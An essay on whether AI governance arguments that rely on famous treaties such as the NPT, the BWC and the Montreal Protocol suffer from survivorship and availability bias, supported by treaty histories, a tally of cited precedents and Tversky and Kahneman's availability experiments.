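# Famous treaties and biased base rates in AI governance analogies

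## Treaties, base rates and two kinds of bias

People who propose an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) usually argue from older treaties. The three they cite most are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. States have made many thousands of other agreements. Most are obscure, some never took effect, and some ended almost unnoticed. An estimate of an AI agreement's prospects based on the famous treaties may therefore be wrong, and the error grows the more those treaties differ from the rest.

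A forecaster looking at a proposed AI accord has to estimate whether states will conclude it, whether it will take effect, whether it will last and whether it will work. Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is the share of cases in a reference class that had a given outcome. A reference class is a defined group of cases. They then adjust that starting estimate for the particulars of the new case.

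*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, covers four strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. START I entered into force in 1994 and ran out in 2009. START II never entered into force. SORT took effect in 2003 and was replaced in 2011 by New START, which expired in February 2026, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The same four treaties therefore give a base rate of 75% for taking effect and zero for being in force today. Adding the NPT, which also concerns nuclear arms, would raise these rates to 80% and 20%. Four or five cases are too few to carry much weight, and the rates cannot show whether an AI accord belongs with arms control, environmental treaties or something else.

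### The life of an agreement

Many proposed agreements are never adopted. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international oversight of atomic energy. Carl Robichaud, in an Asterisk essay on why so few countries have nuclear weapons, judges that the plan had little chance amid Cold War tensions. A nonregime is a policy area in which states have made no multilateral agreement, although one might have been expected.

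A successful negotiation produces an agreed text, which governments then sign. For most major treaties, signing does not yet commit a state to carry out the terms. The state must also ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to be bound by it, and this often requires a vote in parliament first. The treaty becomes legally binding when it enters into force, usually after a set number of states have ratified it.

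A treaty can have many ratifications and still not enter into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 had the formal consent of 178 states by 1 May 2025, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2025), but it was not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them have not ratified it. In law, it is so far a stillborn agreement, meaning one that states drafted or signed but that never entered into force. START II is another example. The test-ban treaty may still have had an effect. An organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear tests, and from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only state to announce any.

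Once in force, some agreements are run by an intergovernmental organisation (IGO), a body that three or more states set up by agreement, with a secretariat and regular meetings. An IGO that keeps its staff and keeps meeting but makes little progress on its mandate is a zombie organisation.

A lapsed agreement is one that took effect and then expired, ended or fell out of use. A party may leave, as the United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018, two years after it took effect, although the other parties carried on for a time. An agreement may also reach its end date, as New START did after about fifteen years. Russia had halted inspections under that treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, as Wasil and colleagues recount, though Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the warhead limits. The treaty's life is therefore shorter if measured by working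 inspections. Disuse is harder to date. For example, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases still had 192 parties in 2025, but its last round of emission targets ended in 2020.

Success therefore means something different at each stage. Negotiators reached agreement on START II, but it never took effect. Kyoto took effect and still has members, but it no longer sets current targets for any of them. The BWC has remained in force for decades, even though some of its parties have broken it.

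### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The first text covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, which are used to put out fires. It required countries to roughly halve CFCs by the end of the century. The protocol took effect in January 1989, about sixteen months after it was adopted. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to phase CFCs out altogether and created a fund through which richer countries pay for poorer ones to switch away from the controlled chemicals. The protocol also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries that have not joined.

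By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol. The parties have since ended nearly all production of the main controlled substances for the uses it restricts. The 2022 scientific assessment, which the UN's environment and weather agencies sponsor, projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

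The Montreal Protocol's record has flaws. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although its reported production had fallen to almost nothing by 2010. Scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Manufacturers had also replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. In response, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016 to phase down HFCs.

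The protocol remains in force in late 2026, and much of the work under it now concerns HFCs. In May 2025, the United Nations listed 197 parties to each of the four amendments of the 1990s and 163 to the Kigali Amendment. Of the three famous treaties, the protocol has the clearest claim to success at every stage, from its quick entry into force to a measurable change in the atmosphere.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

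The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970. States that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to pass the technology on, and all other parties agreed not to acquire such weapons. Those other parties also agreed to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting of nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The nuclear-armed parties promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty also provides for cooperation on civilian nuclear power. Its original term was 25 years, but in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

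In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit in Washington, credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the arrangements around it with averting a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Robichaud gives the treaty itself a smaller share of the credit. He writes in Asterisk that it was "more signal than barrier" in its early years, and he attributes the outcome to a combination of security guarantees to allies, export controls, the threat of sanctions or air strikes, and a norm against acquiring the bomb that developed over time. He also notes that the early pessimists thought the obstacles were technical and overlooked the political ones. If so, part of the gap between Kennedy's 25 and today's nine is due to poor forecasting, and the gap is not an estimate of the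 treaty's effect.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. Iraq ran a covert weapons programme while it was a party, and North Korea and Romania secretly extracted plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Its status is disputed, so counts of the treaty's parties differ by one. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) gives 190, while Robichaud gives 191. Disarmament has gone less well than non-proliferation. The nine nuclear-armed states held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate reported by Geo News.

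The parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review it. On 22 May 2026 the president of the latest conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that they could not agree on a final document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes this as the third failure in a row. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it. Iran rejected it, and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage that condemned US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. In 2022 the main obstacle was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and in 2015 it was a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that another dispute might have blocked the 2026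 document even without the one over Iran, and reports that Russia, China and Iran also blocked a procedural agreement on how to improve the reviews.

The dispute then moved to the IAEA. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the strikes of June 2025. On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, where Russian and Chinese opposition makes action unlikely, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). By November Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty, according to the headline of Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports one bill to leave and quotes Article X, which permits withdrawal if a state decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised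 its supreme interests. Iran's foreign ministry has since said that it knows of no decision to withdraw and that the country still considers itself bound, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The treaty remains in force, and a review conference that ends without a final document does not change any of its obligations.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

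Parties to the BWC may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The convention took effect in 1975. Unlike the NPT, it has no inspectorate and no formal verification procedure.

The Soviet Union was among the convention's founding parties and one of the three governments that hold its official documents. It broke the convention from the start, with a secret biological weapons programme that became the largest in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when defectors described it around the end of the Cold War. Wasil and colleagues point out that the programme had gone undetected under the convention, which relied on states to report on themselves.

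In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention, centred on verification. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, partly because inspections might expose proprietary information. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes the Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini on the "21-year-old deadlock" that followed.

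Informed observers disagree about whether such a treaty counts as a success. Wasil and colleagues hold that the lack of verification has undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the convention's meetings, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators had feared, and that the convention was a major reason. The first view concerns whether a party could cheat undetected, and the second concerns how many states armed themselves. Guthrie's claim is hard to test because some states had lost interest in these weapons for their own reasons. The United States, for example, renounced its programme in 1969, before the convention existed.

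In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including through verification. By the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed on 93.5% of its draft report, either formally or in informal talks. That figure overstates the progress, because agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the whole text fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology among the points still in deep dispute. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Bencini told delegates in August that the whole process risked imploding without a deal.

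### Availability and survivorship

A forecaster can end up with an unrepresentative sample of agreements in two separate ways. The first is availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in the early 1970s. It affects which cases people recall, so a lawyer with a complete treaty register on the shelf may still think of the Montreal Protocol first. The second is survivorship bias, the error that arises when cases that failed or vanished are missing from the sample. Because the gap is in the record itself, even a forecaster with a perfect memory would miss drafts that no archive kept.

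The United Nations list cited above shows how a record can do this. It has 45 entries, each with at least 162 parties, and only the test ban is not in force. Someone who used it as a sampling frame, the list from which cases are drawn, would conclude that 98% of treaties take effect. But the UN compiled it to show which treaties are close to universal membership, so an agreement that few states joined, such as START II, could not appear on it. The NPT and the BWC are also absent, but because governments, rather than the UN Secretary-General, hold their official documents.

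Availability bias and survivorship bias need different remedies. Drawing cases from a treaty register instead of from memory addresses availability bias. It helps with survivorship bias only if the register also includes treaties that never took effect and treaties that lapsed. Otherwise, even a careful count will be wrong. Both biases can affect which agreements AI governance writers cite as precedents, because writers can only use cases that were recorded and that they remember or find in a search. Writers also have good reasons for choosing the cases they do. An AI accord among great powers would probably be well known, and the NPT may well resemble it more than a fisheries agreement does.

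Survivorship bias tends to make success look too common, because failure often removes a case from the record. Availability bias can work in either direction. A spectacular failure can be as memorable as a triumph. The League of Nations is far better known than most bodies that worked, and the Soviet programme is one of the first things that specialists mention about the BWC. People can also see the same treaty as a success at one time and a failure at another. In November 2026 the NPT is likely to remind them of Iran, while a few years earlier it might have reminded them of Kennedy's forecast. Quiet successes are forgotten along with quiet failures. SORT took effect, ran for eight years and was replaced by a successor, yet few people outside arms control could name it. The selection ratio, which is how many times more likely a successful agreement is to be cited than an unsuccessful one,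 determines whether the remaining cases make success look too common or too rare.

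## Which agreements AI governance writing cites

The cited set is the group of agreements that AI governance writers name as precedents. Much of the evidence about it concerns nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports. She paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "nuclear governance", "arms control", "IAEA", "nonproliferation" and "CERN", the European physics laboratory. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, and she found more through their reference lists.

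Because of its search terms, the review would probably have missed a paper built entirely on the Montreal Protocol, and the works it found were bound to cite nuclear precedents. It therefore shows which precedents recur among writers who have already turned to the nuclear field, but not whether AI writers cite nuclear treaties more often than treaties on trade, fisheries or the environment. Hatz also excluded works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, which may have removed some of the analogy's critics.

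She sorts the 43 works into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** These works cover the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the early 1950s. They study physicists' attempts to keep their research secret and the failed plans for international control.
- **Security and strategy.** Writers here borrow concepts such as deterrence. Several compare limits on advanced computer chips with controls on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need.
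- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA dominates, and Hatz lists ten works that discuss it as a model. Writers on military AI also cite the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, along with START, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the BWC.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** The precedents are national nuclear regulators, liability rules and systems for reporting accidents.

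Many of the precedents that AI governance writing cites are not treaties, so the group as a whole cannot be used to calculate a survival rate for treaties. The IAEA is an organisation, the early plans for international control were proposals, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a national agency.

The favoured precedents have also changed. Hatz finds that early works often discussed the 1940s, when governments failed to bring atomic energy under international control, while more recent ones often discuss the IAEA, the NPT and later arms control treaties. Writers may therefore have moved from a failed plan to agreements that at least took effect, although some recent works still discuss the 1940s at length.

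### Two lists of cases

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines the exit terms of eight agreements or pairs of agreements for guidance on how a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI should eventually be relaxed or ended. Six concern weapons: START and its successors, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the NPT, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the BWC. The other two are the Paris Agreement of 2015 on climate change, and the Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. Finke chose agreements that tried to reduce large risks arising from failures of coordination.

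None of the eight agreements specifies when its purpose would count as achieved and the agreement would end. Five let a party leave under much the same condition, that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The two environmental agreements let a party leave with a year's notice after waiting three or four years. The Washington Naval Treaty required no reason, but a party had to wait about 14 years and then give two years' notice.

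Drafters evidently reused wording from earlier texts, so the eight treaties are not eight independent tests of how to write an exit clause. The same is true of institutions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, was modelled on the IAEA, as Wasil and colleagues note.

Wasil and colleagues select their cases more narrowly, from international security agreements on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. The five cases are the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, the BWC and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary scheme of 1996 under which states coordinate controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology. For each case, they describe the purpose, the powers, the governance and at least one instance of suspected non-compliance. Syria continued to use chemical weapons after it joined the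 Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Russia has blocked updates to Wassenaar's control lists, which members can change only by consensus.

This design includes failures, but mostly within agreements that took effect and were still operating, at least in part, in 2024. START II, which never took effect, gets a single sentence in the account of related treaties that were more successful. All eight of Finke's entries took effect too. A reader could therefore learn a good deal from either list about cheating, deadlock and withdrawal, but almost nothing about the chance that a signed treaty never becomes binding.

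### Wider reviews and public proposals

The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Maas and Villalobos, collects 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models, such as building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions and running joint research. It also identifies 35 institutions that writers often cite as examples and 24 that they rarely explore but that seem promising.

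The common examples extend well beyond arms control. They include the World Trade Organization, the bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Rarely explored examples include the secretariat of the treaty on trade in endangered species and the European programme that monitors air pollution across borders. More surprisingly, Maas and Villalobos also count the OPCW and the small unit that supports the BWC as rarely explored. Wasil and colleagues discussed both the OPCW and the BWC a year later, so an example can become familiar quickly.

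The review covers proposals for new institutions and warns that such proposals may underestimate how much global governance has changed. States now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies, and the United States has shifted towards non-binding agreements. If so, even a complete list of treaties from the 1960s and 1970s could give a poor estimate for the 2020s. This problem comes from the choice of reference class, so it would remain even if writers remembered every old treaty equally well.

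Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares technologies instead of treaties. His four cases are nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He says he chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to apply their governance models to AI, and partly because they differ from one another. The first reason amounts to selection by fame. That suits his purpose of checking whether popular comparisons hold up, but it would be a bad way to draw a sample for estimating success rates. He judges that efforts against nuclear proliferation had mixed success, and he is wary of using the governance of encryption as a model.

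Public proposals draw on a smaller set of precedents. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a body like the IAEA. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, called for an AI safety agency modelled on the NPT and the IAEA. Ho (2023), at Google DeepMind, observed in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* that many discussions draw on analogies with the International Civil Aviation Organization. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, brought experts together to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

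Other work on AI governance has little need for a treaty precedent. Hatz notes that the European Union's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles draw on product safety law and ideas of responsible innovation. Legal scholars who hold that existing international law covers AI need not cite a successful treaty as a template for a new one. A count limited to texts that cite treaties would miss these approaches and make AI governance look more dependent on famous agreements than it is.

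### A small tally

Five texts that compare several agreements give a rough idea of which ones recur. The first three are Finke's study, the study by Wasil and colleagues, and the section on nuclear technology in Vermeer's report. The fourth is McNamara's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. The fifth is BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a set of excerpts for students of AI safety.

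The tally counts each agreement on arms, sensitive technology or the environment once per text that names it. It includes the IAEA because the agency's founding statute is a treaty. It omits studies of a single case, and it omits literature reviews because they would count other writers' citations again. The texts are a convenience sample of research and teaching material, and the tally is illustrative. It cannot show which agreements diplomats or company leaders cite, or which are cited in draft treaties.

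| Agreement | Texts naming it (of 5) | Use as model or warning |
|---|---:|---|
| NPT | 5 | Mostly a model; Finke warns of disputes over withdrawal |
| IAEA | 4 | Model for inspections; Wasil and colleagues warn of weak enforcement |
| New START | 4 | Model for inspections; warning about suspension and collapse |
| START (1991) | 3 | Model for inspections and for limits on powerful technology |
| INF Treaty | 3 | Success in BlueDot Impact; warning in McNamara |
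| Chemical Weapons Convention | 2 | Model for inspections; warning over Syria |
| BWC | 2 | Warning about missing verification |
| ABM Treaty | 2 | Success in BlueDot Impact; warning in Finke |
| Test-ban treaty of 1996 | 2 | Warning in McNamara; incomplete effort in Vermeer |
| Montreal Protocol | 2 | Model |
| Nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties | 2 | Model for regional limits |
| SORT | 2 | Passing mention |

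Only the NPT appears in all five texts. The BWC and the Montreal Protocol appear in two each, and the BWC would reach three if the tally counted a reference in BlueDot's excerpts to bans on biological weapons. Roughly twenty other agreements appear in one text each, including the Kyoto Protocol, the Outer Space Treaty and the Wassenaar Arrangement. This evidence seems strong enough to place the NPT among the most cited treaties. It is weaker for the BWC and the Montreal Protocol, although a sample with more environmental texts would favour the Montreal Protocol.

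Six of the twelve agreements in the table are in force. Five have ended, all of them arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the test ban has never taken effect. Treating the table as a sample would suggest that about 92% of agreements take effect and that half are in force today. Only the first figure looks flattering, so any bias in the cited set may differ from one stage of an agreement's life to the next. Measuring that bias requires data on the wider population of agreements.

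Whether the ABM and INF treaties count as successes depends on what a writer means by success. Paul Scharre, in a 2018 book that BlueDot Impact excerpts, lists both among bans on destabilising weapons that had "generally succeeded". The United States had left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and would leave the INF Treaty in 2019. Finke treats the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as a reason for caution about exit clauses, and McNamara cites the INF Treaty as one that collapsed because relations between the great powers worsened. These judgements are compatible if a treaty can restrain its parties for decades and then collapse, but they would produce different entries in a table of successes and failures.

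### The Baruch Plan and other cited failures

AI governance writing does not cite only agreements that worked, since it prominently cites the Baruch Plan, which was never adopted. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written for the US government, proposed a United Nations authority that would own and run all uranium mines, refineries and plants producing fissile material. It would also supply and inspect national power stations. The United States then presented a revised version to the United Nations, which became known as the Baruch Plan after the American delegate who presented it.

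The forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* applies the plan's history to superintelligent AI, though its author is unsure which lessons matter most. According to the post, bargaining over the changes the Soviet Union demanded continued until the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, and the UN commission in charge of it was dissolved in 1952. The IAEA followed in 1957, with much weaker powers than the plan had proposed.

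Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode in detail in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which covers 1944 to 1951. They found that radical plans for international control could win wide support, even from sceptics, but that this support was fragile. Hatz reports that they attribute the decline in support to Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring within the United States. Hatz also reviews a 2025 work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

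Other failures appear in the literature. Maas and Villalobos mention proposals from the early and mid-twentieth century to regulate military aviation worldwide, which governments never carried out. BlueDot Impact includes an essay by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the disappointing Kyoto Protocol. Some precedents are cited as both models and warnings. Atoms for Peace, the American programme of 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology, inspired a proposal called "Chips for Peace" that would share the benefits of AI while restricting access to chips. Vermeer writes that the original programme probably accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons, though it also produced important parts of the system for controlling them.

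These examples weaken the charge of bias but don't rule it out. The Baruch Plan is a famous failure from the start of the Cold War, and the fact that it is cited does not mean that a regional transport treaty that too few states ratified is as likely to be cited. Estimating the selection ratio requires knowing how many successes and failures writers passed over, which a list of the agreements they cited does not show.

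Some people in the field have noticed this selection problem. McNamara calls the debate over nuclear analogies "sometimes too narrow or overly selective" and recommends a wider look at arms control. The Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* observes that the nuclear regime consists of the instruments states were willing to accept, which were not necessarily the most reliable. A designer who studied only those instruments would learn little about stronger ones that governments refused.

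### Analogies that do not estimate a rate

Most critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is too different from nuclear technology because AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is harder to detect than uranium. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) adds that the nuclear frame inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

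Hatz replies that analogies can be useful without close similarity, for example by supplying concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage deters any state from racing alone to superintelligence. Stafford and colleagues combined models of nuclear arms races with models of patent races. They found that investment in safety can sometimes increase risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

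Analogies can also supply warnings. Toby Ord used Soviet spying on the wartime atomic bomb project to argue that secrecy cannot be relied on to preserve a lead, so AI safety work should not be left until just before powerful AI arrives. Analogies can widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss, too. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) revived an idea that many thinkers favoured in the early nuclear era, an international monopoly over a dangerous technology.

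Hatz offers this as an answer to the objection about similarity and does not discuss representative samples, but her point partly applies to them too. A concept can be useful whether it comes from a typical case or a strange one, and a single case is enough to show that something is possible. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report shows that a major government once took international ownership of a technology seriously, however such ideas usually fare.

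Warnings are more exposed to biased case selection than the other two uses. One case can show that a plan can fail, but a claim about why it failed implies a comparison with other plans. Some writers conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject a proposal that locks in one country's technological advantage. The NPT also preserved an advantage, for the states that had already tested nuclear weapons, yet nearly every country joined it. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the difference to the superpowers' vulnerability to each other by the 1960s and their shared interest in limiting the spread of weapons. They may well be right, but the warning had to be revised after a second case, and it might need revising again after a third or fourth.

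### Arguments that do infer feasibility

The objection about biased samples applies most directly when a writer uses a few cases to claim what states are likely to accept or what will probably work. Emery-Xu and colleagues do this when they argue about which kinds of AI regime are viable. They write that there is "only one multilateral option with a strong historical precedent" for powerful technologies with military uses, namely a non-proliferation regime with added norms on use. From this they infer that such a regime may be the necessary foundation for AI governance. They also find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

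The first claim rests on one success, which can show that success is possible but not how often it happens. The second is inferred from a lack of cases, so it is only as reliable as the search for them. Finke's list includes two possible exceptions, the Washington Naval Treaty and the ABM Treaty, since both limited the arms of major powers. Whether they count depends on whether other ships or missiles were adequate substitutes. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell which regime is most feasible, and they recommend steps that would help under several.

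Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the failed Baruch Plan with the more successful NPT and conclude that a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of stability and the benefits of restraint. They base this forecast on the incentives of rival powers as well as on the two outcomes. Sunstein also uses incentives to explain the different outcomes of the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols. He argues that the United States expected to gain from Montreal even if it acted alone but expected to lose under Kyoto, and that a climate agreement is unlikely to be effective without American self-interest behind it. Additional treaties could test either explanation, but a different pair of famous examples would not automatically overturn it.

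The choice of cases visibly affects what writers conclude about verification. Wasil and colleagues compare the inspection powers of the IAEA, the OPCW and START with the BWC, which has no inspections, and infer that any international AI agreement will probably need verification as a foundation. Scharre, in the excerpt BlueDot Impact provides, looks at a wider range of weapons bans, including those on expanding bullets, blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, as well as failed attempts to regulate submarine warfare and aerial bombing. He finds that some successful bans had no inspections, and concludes that countries mainly need enough transparency to see whether others are complying. He also finds that complete bans have fared better than complicated rules on how to use a weapon.

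Scharre's range of cases is broader and contains more failures, which makes it the better guide to whether inspections are strictly necessary. It may be a worse guide to AI, because a country gives up far less by renouncing blinding lasers than by halting work on a technology that could transform its economy and armed forces. Wasil and colleagues base their claim about verification partly on AI's strategic value. A larger sample and a more similar one can support different conclusions, and neither study settles whether size or similarity matters more here.

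Finke bases one piece of advice on three well-known treaties. He would omit a withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and controversial withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. However, he gives precedent the lowest weight of his four criteria and assumes that some outside state could catch up, so he recommends a withdrawal clause with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is roughly the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre. He then compares it with the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010, where it falls at the 28th percentile. That comparison depends on how Koremenos and Nau selected the agreements rather than on which treaties Finke happens to remember.

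## What experiments show about fame and judged frequency

Finke could compare his four-month notice period with 86 agreements because Koremenos and Nau had already analysed them. A writer without such a list has to judge from memory how often agreements take effect or last. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, mostly with members of the public or students, and with much simpler material than treaties.

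### The famous-names experiment

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) tested whether people overestimate the size of a group when its members are easy to remember. They recruited participants through the student newspaper at Stanford University and played them a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some of the names were very famous at the time, such as Richard Nixon and Elizabeth Taylor, and others were less famous, such as William Fulbright and Lana Turner.

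Each of the four lists named 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other, so the famous group was always smaller by one. The famous people were women in two lists and men in the other two, so a general tendency to expect more men could not explain the result.

After the recording, 86 listeners wrote down as many names as they could. On average, they remembered 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the other 20. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Guessing would have produced about 50 errors.

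On average, listeners were about 1.5 times as likely to recall a famous name as a less famous one. Someone who treated the recalled names as a fair sample would have estimated that famous names made up 59% of the list, when they made up 49%. This ratio resembles the selection ratio for treaties, but it compares famous names with less famous ones instead of successes with failures.

Listeners said only which group was larger, and the groups differed by one name, so a slight distortion was enough to reverse the answer. The 80 errors out of 99 therefore do not measure the size of the bias. Because some people recalled the names and others judged the groups, the experiment also cannot show that the listeners who remembered the largest number of famous names made the worst judgements.

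The errors favoured whichever sex had the famous names. Famous treaties should likewise inflate the apparent frequency of whatever outcome most of them share.

About a decade later, psychologists ran three more experiments of a similar type to see whether other ways of making names memorable had the same effect. When they repeated the non-famous names, people recalled more of them and gave higher estimates of their number. Making the non-famous names more salient had a similar effect. Neither prior knowledge nor practice changed how much participants relied on the shortcut.

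These results strengthen the case that memory causes the error, since famous and obscure names differ in more than how easily people remember them. They also suggest that repeated citation could make a treaty's outcome seem more common, whatever made the treaty famous. However, listeners who heard the same names several times may have partly confused the number of repetitions with the number of names.

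### Larger errors, and when the shortcut works

Another experiment in the 1973 paper gives a better idea of how large such errors can be. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people judged most of them to be more common in first place. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place. The median estimate for each letter was a ratio of two to one. For K, the true ratio was about two to one in the opposite direction, so the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about four. Offering payment for accuracy had no effect.

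Tversky and Kahneman chose these letters because they expected the shortcut to fail. In the word count they used, only eight consonants were more common in third place than in first, so the shortcut would have given the right order for most other consonants. They consider availability a generally useful guide because common things tend to be easier to recall.

People are also good at judging how much they could recall. In another experiment, 28 participants had seven seconds to estimate how many examples of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, their estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers participants actually produced. An expert may therefore judge accurately how many successful treaties they can recall, but that number may still be a poor guide to how many exist.

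The wording of a question can change which shortcut people use. Tversky and Kahneman showed 73 students a grid of six rows, each with five Xs and one O, and asked about paths that pass through one symbol per row. Of these students, 54 thought that more paths had six Xs than had five Xs and one O. About 33% of paths have six Xs and 40% have five. The researchers then gave 82 people the same problem as a card game, in which six players each draw from a deck where five-sixths of the cards are marked X, and 71 got the order right.

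According to Tversky and Kahneman, the grid drew attention to individual paths, and all-X paths are easy to imagine. The card problem gave the overall proportions, and people chose the result that most resembled them. A policy paper that names three treaties presents individual cases, as the grid did. Opening with the share of all agreements that took effect might prompt readers to reason from the whole group instead. But people given the card problem did not necessarily reason any better, since the correct answer happened to be the one that most resembled the deck.

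Existing associations also affect how often people think two things occur together. In another of the 1973 experiments, listeners heard pairs of words two or three times each. Some pairs were natural partners, such as "knife" and "fork", and others were unrelated, such as "head" and "fork". The 68 listeners who judged how often each pair had occurred gave higher figures for the natural partners, although both kinds had occurred equally often. A base rate for treaties measures how often a type of agreement has a particular outcome, so someone who already associates arms control with cheating, or ozone protection with success, might overestimate how often they occur together.

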